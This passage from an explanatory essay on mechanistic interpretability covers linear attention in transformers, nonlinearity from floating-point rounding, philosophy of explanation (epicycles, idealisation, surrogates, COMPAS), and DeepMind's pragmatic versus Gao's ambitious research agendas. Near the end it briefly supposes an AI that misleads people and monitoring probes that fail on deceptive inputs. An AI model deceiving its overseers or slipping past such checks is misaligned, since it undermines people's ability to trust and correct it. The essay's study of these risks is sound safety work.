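Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping parts of them random or nearly so. These scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. In one version, however, each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value. That allows a learned component of up to 0.6, so this version was far from random. The comparison is stronger evidence against the usual scores than against the autoencoders.

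### Linear attention in small transformers

Approximation can also help identify an algorithm. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict sequences of vectors in which each vector is the previous one multiplied by a fixed matrix, s_(j+1) = Ws_j. W is different for every sequence, so the network must infer it from the sequence itself.

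Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network fits a matrix Φ by reducing the squared error

½Σⱼ‖s_(j+1) − Φs_j‖².

Starting from Φ = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives Φ = ηΣⱼ s_(j+1)s_jᵀ. The prediction for the vector after s_t is then

Φs_t = ηΣⱼ s_(j+1)(s_j·s_t).

An attention layer can compute this sum by taking the dot product of s_t with each earlier vector and using it to weight the vector that followed. The layer must use linear attention, which applies the dot products directly as weights. Standard attention first turns them into proportions with softmax.

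When the researchers trained a single layer of linear attention, its weights closely matched this formula. In full transformers with softmax, MLP blocks and normalisation, they trained a linear attention layer to reproduce one attention layer's recorded outputs, then substituted it for the original. From the second layer on, the substitution barely affected prediction error if the vectors had enough dimensions, but it failed in the first layer.

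This pattern helps distinguish the least-squares account from a rival theory, in which the network finds the most similar earlier vector and copies what followed it (an induction head). Under that theory, linear attention should have failed in the later layers too, because picking out one match requires softmax to be strongly nonlinear. The failure in the first layer also fits the least-squares account. That layer joins each vector to the one before it, giving later layers pairs to learn from, and softmax is well suited to such exact copying.

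Other evidence supported the same conclusion. Linear probes predicted the next vector more accurately with each layer. As sequences grew longer, the prediction error of transformers with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of the proposed algorithm. The replacement test alone would be less convincing, because it changed one layer at a time and measured only the error.

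Linear attention is also linear only in a narrow sense. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) proves that when a transformer with only linear attention layers receives examples followed by a query, every layer's output for the query is a linear function of the query. The coefficients, however, can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the examples. In the formula above, doubling every vector in the sequence multiplies the one-step prediction by eight. The experiment is therefore evidence that the transformer implements an algorithm that learns a linear rule, not that the transformer is a linear function of its input.

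### Nonlinearity from rounding

Jakob Foerster of OpenAI showed in 2017 that a network can compute nonlinearly even when every layer is mathematically linear. In the 32-bit format, the smallest positive number a computer can store with full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and some systems replace anything closer to zero with zero. If m is that smallest number, halving 3m and doubling the result gives 3m again, but halving 1.5m gives 0.75m, which is rounded to zero and stays zero when doubled. The two steps should cancel, but together they turn small inputs into zero and leave larger ones unchanged, which is nonlinear.

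Foerster trained a deep linear network to classify handwritten digits while keeping its activations small enough for rounding to matter. Ordinary gradient descent could not exploit the rounding because its derivatives treat each layer as linear, so Foerster used an evolutionary method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that improve the result. Accuracy on test images reached 96.7 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the same network trained by gradient descent.

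Multiplying this network's weight matrices together would give a single matrix that does not reproduce the network's behaviour. The example shows that a network with a linear formula can still behave nonlinearly, but it required deliberately tiny activations and gives no reason to suspect that ordinary networks compute this way.

### From small networks to large ones

These examples prove what networks can do, but they don't show how often large models do it. Onion representations are probably less common in large transformers. The larger recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues tested represented the same sequences linearly, and a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens instead of storing it all in one state.

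The small network's algorithm for modular addition also carries over only partly to Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues found that the larger model does not add months by rotating a circle, but it still multiplies linearly readable quantities, as the small network does.

The linear-attention result depends on tasks where fitting a linear rule works well. Vladymyrov and colleagues say that how large language models learn from examples in their prompts is still a major open problem. They cite several studies in which induction heads are crucial for simple tasks such as copying, so softmax's nonlinearity may matter more in those models.

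Random-network controls are easier to apply to large models because they do not require knowing the model's algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some versions take little compute, such as randomising a single block or shuffling the labels. These controls may also be more necessary for large models, since explanation scores separated trained from random networks less clearly in larger Pythia models.

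## Whether a good approximation counts as an explanation

Researchers can agree on every measurement of a linear approximation and still disagree about whether it explains the network. The line fitted to max(s, 0), for example, matches it closely but has no gate. Philosophers of science argued about such models long before neural networks existed, and a standard example comes from ancient astronomy.

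### Epicycles

In the second century, Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions by supposing that each planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle. The philosopher Carl Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, treats this as a phenomenal model, one that reproduces what a system does without describing how the system does it. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) turned this contrast into the rule that a model explains only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism.

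Two circles put the planet at

R₁e^(iω₁t) + R₂e^(iω₂t),

where the R's give the circles' sizes and starting positions, the ω's are their speeds, and complex numbers stand for points in a plane. Adding more circles adds more terms, and enough terms can approximate any path that repeats. Once the speeds are fixed, finding the R's is ordinary linear regression. A close fit is therefore no evidence that planets ride on circles.

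Still, the formula has a physical basis. If Earth and Mars circled the Sun at constant speeds, the position of Mars relative to Earth would be exactly the sum of two such terms. The epicycle of Mars goes round once a year because it reproduces Earth's orbit, which the model wrongly attributes to Mars. For an observer on Jupiter, the second circle would take about twelve years, the length of Jupiter's orbit. The Sun-centred account predicts this change, but the epicycles fitted on Earth do not.

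Craver's main reason for preferring mechanisms is similarly practical. Knowing a mechanism lets us answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. He illustrates this with Daniel Povinelli's experiments, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Three of seven learned to avoid the trap, apparently by always inserting the stick at the end farther from the peanut. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, they kept following this rule, which had worked on the original task but included nothing about how the trap worked.

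Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, replies that some models explain without such a mapping. These "minimal models" explain why many different systems share a behaviour by showing that their differences don't affect it. Similarly, the theory that derives a circle of months from the symmetry of word statistics explains why so many language models contain the circle, although it doesn't describe any particular model's mechanism. Explaining how one of those models adds six months to August, however, does require its mechanism.

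### Approximations and idealisations

Norton's distinction between approximation and idealisation helps to show what a linear account claims. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), he defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system under study, and an idealisation as a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties roughly match those of the first.

Norton's example is a body falling through air. If resistance is proportional to speed, with coefficient k, the speed after time t is

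(g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − ½gkt² + …

The first term, gt, is the tangent at the start of the fall. With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and k = 0.1 per second, it is 5 per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after ten. So gt only approximates the speed of this body. It is also the exact speed of a body falling in a vacuum, and anyone who uses that second body to describe the first is using an idealisation.

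An approximation cannot always be turned into an idealisation. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched along one axis, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. That number describes very long ellipsoids well, but an infinitely long version would be a cylinder, whose ratio is 2.

A tangent to a network is merely an approximation if people use it to estimate outputs near one input. GPT-2 with a linear map in place of an MLP block is a second system that researchers can run, so they need to ask which of its properties the original shares. Norton points out that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we ask how blocks stack, but not when we ask whether they float. Similarly, the kernels of infinitely wide networks stay fixed during training, but this doesn't show that the kernels of practical networks do too.

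Michael Strevens holds that an idealisation is harmless if it distorts only details that make no difference to what we want to explain. For instance, treating a gate as permanently open does no harm if it never closes on the inputs in question. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* calls this the standard view and argues against it, because in many models the distortions cannot be separated from the accurate parts. Balogh's work on GPT-2 Medium somewhat supports this objection. When Balogh replaced parts of the model with linear maps, each replacement did little damage alone, but twelve together did far more than the individual results suggested.

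### Real parts and an unbroken chain

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the demand for mechanisms to neural networks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network that handles new inputs well has learned structure from its training data, and its internal computations use that structure.
2. Those computations cause its outputs.
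3. To explain an output is to describe how it came about.
4. An explanation is therefore good to the extent that it matches the internal computations, and matching the outputs is not enough.

They set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level.** It concerns the network itself, not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's probabilities.
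- **Ontic.** It refers to things that really exist in the network. An explanation of why a pen fell off a desk fails this condition if it appeals to a push from the aether.
- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect. "All metals expand when heated" states a law without any steps, whereas an account of atoms vibrating harder and moving apart supplies them.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could refute.

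The table applies these conditions to a linear map fitted to an MLP block and to a frozen-gate matrix.

| Condition | Fitted linear map | Frozen-gate matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | Yes | Yes |
| Ontic | In part: its inputs and outputs are real activations, but its matrix matches nothing in the block | Yes: it combines the network's own weights and gate values |
| Causal-mechanistic | No: it skips the neurons between input and output | No: it takes the gates as given and leaves out what set them |
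| Falsifiable | Yes: new inputs can refute it | Only if someone applies it to other inputs |

Neither account counts as an explanation. The frozen-gate matrix is built from real parts of the block but omits some causes of the block's output. The fitted map makes a riskier prediction, but none of its parts correspond to the block's neurons.

How much these conditions exclude depends on how one measures a match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful if the activations it gives at every layer closely match the network's own on a chosen set of inputs. By that measure alone, the linear maps between successive transformer layers that scored 0.99 would be nearly faithful, although they contain no gates. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the explanation's causal structure to match the network's, which rules such maps out.

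A perfect match is not sufficient either. They point out that the full list of arithmetic operations behind any network's output is a true and complete explanation of that output, but it is far too long to help anyone understand it. They want explanations that compress the computation into terms people can grasp, but admit that this may not always be possible. Explanatory optimism, their name for the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in such systems, is unproven.

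### Whether there is one true explanation

Requiring an explanation to match a network's computation presupposes that the network has a definite computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption with a version of the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism. A theory that keeps making accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. Similarly, an account that correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer, including after interventions, probably describes the network's real computation.

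Predictive success alone is a poor guide to whether an approximation explains a network, as the long use of epicycles in astronomy shows. Success at every layer and under intervention is much harder to achieve by accident, but rival accounts can still pass many of the same tests. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi report a case in which two research groups studied the same model on the same task and published seemingly valid explanations that proposed incompatible mechanisms.

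One of their proposals for choosing between rivals comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that a good explanation is hard to vary. They formalise this with the score

log P(data | explanation) − complexity of the explanation.

An explanation is hard to vary if every small change to it lowers its score, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. Adding a patch such as an epicycle improves the fit but also adds complexity, so it raises the score only if the gain in fit is larger than the penalty for complexity. This test may not single out one explanation, because two quite different explanations can each score higher than all their small variations.

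A system can have more than one set of parts, which creates a deeper difficulty. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that runs their pair-comparison algorithm on bits. One description of the circuit uses the variables B₁ and B₂, which record whether the first and second pairs match. We could instead use B₁ and D, where D records whether B₁ and B₂ are equal. In this second description, the circuit computes D directly from all four bits and copies it to the output. Each description can be converted exactly into the other, including the effects of interventions. But changing B₁ while holding B₂ fixed is one basic change in the first description and a change to both variables in the second. Which description names the "real parts" therefore depends on which changes we treat as basic.

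### Explanations as surrogates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used to answer chosen questions about the network. The title refers to a dead salmon whose brain seemed to respond to photographs because the analysis tested many places in it without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places are all inactive and each has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 500 will look active. The paper reproduces this error in a language model with random weights, where some activations appear to track the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for the number of tests removes such results, but not effects that are well above chance in both trained and random networks.

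To set up an explanation as a statistical problem, a researcher chooses three things:

- a distribution μ over queries, such as "What would the output be if this activation were 2?"
- a set of admissible explanations, such as all linear maps or all circuits
- a measure D of the error in an answer.

If q(N) is the network's true answer to query q, and e(q) is the answer from explanation e, then the quality of e is

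L(e) = average of D(q(N), e(q)) over queries q drawn from μ.

A lower average error means a better explanation, but the choice of queries can change the result completely. For the line fitted to max(s, 0), the average squared error is 0.024 if all the queries concern ordinary inputs, but about 2.5 if one query in ten concerns the case where s is 5 and the gate is forced shut. If even the best admissible explanation has a large error, the whole class of explanations is inadequate. The paper suggests settling debates about the linear representation hypothesis by measuring the lowest error that linear features can achieve.

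The problem is identifiable if only one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher agreed to ignore. This can fail even in a small example. Suppose an input X is 0 or 1, two internal values, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The candidate explanations are the circuits {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. Everything outside a circuit is set to 0.

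If the only query is how the output depends on X, the first three circuits are all perfect. Preferring the smallest leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no preference that treats them alike can break the tie. The circuits give different results once we add queries that force A or B to 1. Forcing A to 1 makes the real output 1 whatever X is, but circuit {B} still outputs X. Circuit {A} fails in the same way when we force B to 1. Only {A, B} gives the correct output for every query, although it is larger than {A} or {B}.

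The paper therefore asks researchers who report a score to also state the queries and the admissible explanations, measure how results vary across datasets and random starting points, and report every explanation that fits equally well. They should also compare the result with suitable controls, because each control tests something different. Randomising one block tests whether that block's training matters, while shuffling the labels tests whether the method would find a pattern in anything.

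One objection is that researchers can choose queries that favour the explanation they already like. The paper acknowledges this and requires only that they disclose their choice. They cannot make an explanation unique by removing queries, because when an exact explanation exists, doing so can only add to the explanations that fit.

This approach is partly compatible with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. Finding the one true mechanism requires evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability means. A surrogate that correctly answers queries about every intervention on the network's internal states must also reproduce the mechanism's causal structure. The remaining disagreement is over whether every explanation has to answer such queries.

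### Rudin's objection to surrogates

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. If a surrogate matched the original exactly, nobody would need the original. If it doesn't, it is wrong in some cases, and users who can't tell which ones have little reason to trust it in any given case. A surrogate can also give nearly the same outputs as the original while relying on different features.

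One of Rudin's examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that race affected the scores even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin answered that COMPAS seemed to depend nonlinearly on age, so the apparent effect of race could come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

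Four people are enough to show how. Suppose a risk score depends only on age and is 4 at age 20, 1 at age 40 and 0 at age 60. The data contain two people from group P, aged 20 and 60, and two from group Q, both aged 40. The linear formula

5 − age/10 + (1 for members of group P)

gives all four scores exactly. It also implies that a 40-year-old in group P would score 2, although the true score is 1 for everyone of that age. The surrogate fits the data perfectly and is wrong about what the score depends on.

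The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022 that idealised models in science also work differently from the systems they represent, yet provide real understanding. This is a good answer to the claim that an imperfect surrogate explains nothing, but it doesn't help users who can't tell which parts of a surrogate to believe. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler come closer to addressing that problem in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), where they accept opaque surrogates for slow physical simulations if scientists know where the surrogate is valid and how it fails.

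Anyone with access to a neural network can easily check an approximation's outputs by running the network on the same input. Rudin's point about features is harder to answer, because discovering that the formula above is wrong requires an intervention, such as changing the group while keeping the age the same.

Rudin's alternative also requires an interpretable model that performs well enough. Rudin argued that one often exists for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and criminal record. No interpretable model comes close to a large language model at writing or programming, so people who study large language models have to choose between imperfect explanations and none.

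### Prediction and control without the mechanism

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it had largely given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. It now works on specific safety problems and judges methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. It recommends starting with the simplest tools, including linear probes and steering, and developing new methods only when those fail.

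The argument for this position is that people want explanations so that they can predict and control a system. On this view, a linear probe that reliably detects dangerous requests is useful whether or not the model itself uses the probe's direction. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that partial understanding could be very useful alongside other safety techniques. The interview's summary describes the aim as identifying 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time.

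If those two figures are independent probabilities, the method would miss about one concept in five. Whether that is acceptable depends on which concepts it misses. Repeated checks and other safeguards will catch many of the misses if they are random, but if they cluster on rare or deceptive inputs, the method will fail where people need it most. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that such failures are likely for any account based on behaviour alone, because there are too many possible inputs to cover and the account must either leave some out or lump different ones together. They also note that an AI's good record is a weak reason to follow its investment advice if the AI may be trying to mislead.

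They give no measurements for this argument, but experiments on linear replacements suggest the same conclusion. The maps Balogh fitted to Wikipedia text did about twice as much damage on fiction, and much of the damage from a replacement occurred on a small share of tokens.

A mechanistic account can also have this weakness. In the network that computes a + max(b − 1, 0), the second term is always zero on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who traced everything active on those inputs would report that the output is a. This account matches every step that matters on ordinary inputs, but it fails when b reaches 2. Only someone who also examined the inactive unit would know about the threshold. Mechanistic work can reveal such thresholds, but the usual practice of studying one behaviour on one set of inputs does not guarantee that it will.

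In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. Gao argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. The COMPAS example presents this problem, because dependence on age and dependence on race can produce the same scores. One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail that an AI system absorbs from the world, and suggested a weaker goal, that a person could answer any specific question about the system, given enough time.

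A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a different objection to the practical approach, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Judging research by its results on chosen tasks may therefore discourage work whose uses nobody can yet foresee, although the DeepMind team does leave room for exploration, with a time limit and a test on a proxy task. The objection is a reasonable argument for funding some open-ended research, but not for accepting a particular mechanistic explanation that predicts nothing new.

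### Facts and purposes

Better experiments could settle some of these disagreements, such as whether COMPAS uses race and whether the results of a given set of interventions are consistent with only one explanation or with several. To address the dispute about unusual inputs, researchers could take a surrogate and a mechanistic account that predict equally well on ordinary inputs, then compare their predictions on inputs that neither was built from. Explanatory optimism is also a factual claim, but it must be stated more precisely before anyone can test it.

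Experiments would not settle other disagreements, because people want explanations for different purposes. An engineer who replaces a layer to save computing time needs only the right outputs. A defendant who asks whether race affected their score needs to know what the score would have been if only their race had been different. A linear surrogate may be good enough for the engineer but mislead the defendant, even if they agree on how the system works and how well the surrogate fits.

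Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept Dmitry Vaintrob's remark, which they quote, that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and they add that how to measure precision also depends on the researcher's aims. But once someone has fixed the question and the precision, whether an explanation meets that standard is not a matter of preference.

*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes the dispute between Nanda and Gao to the lack of an agreed goal for the field. That seems only partly right. Both want to make AI systems easier to understand and control, and they disagree largely about which research will achieve this. Gao expects deeper mechanistic understanding to still apply when models change, while Nanda's team expects more from methods it can test on today's models.
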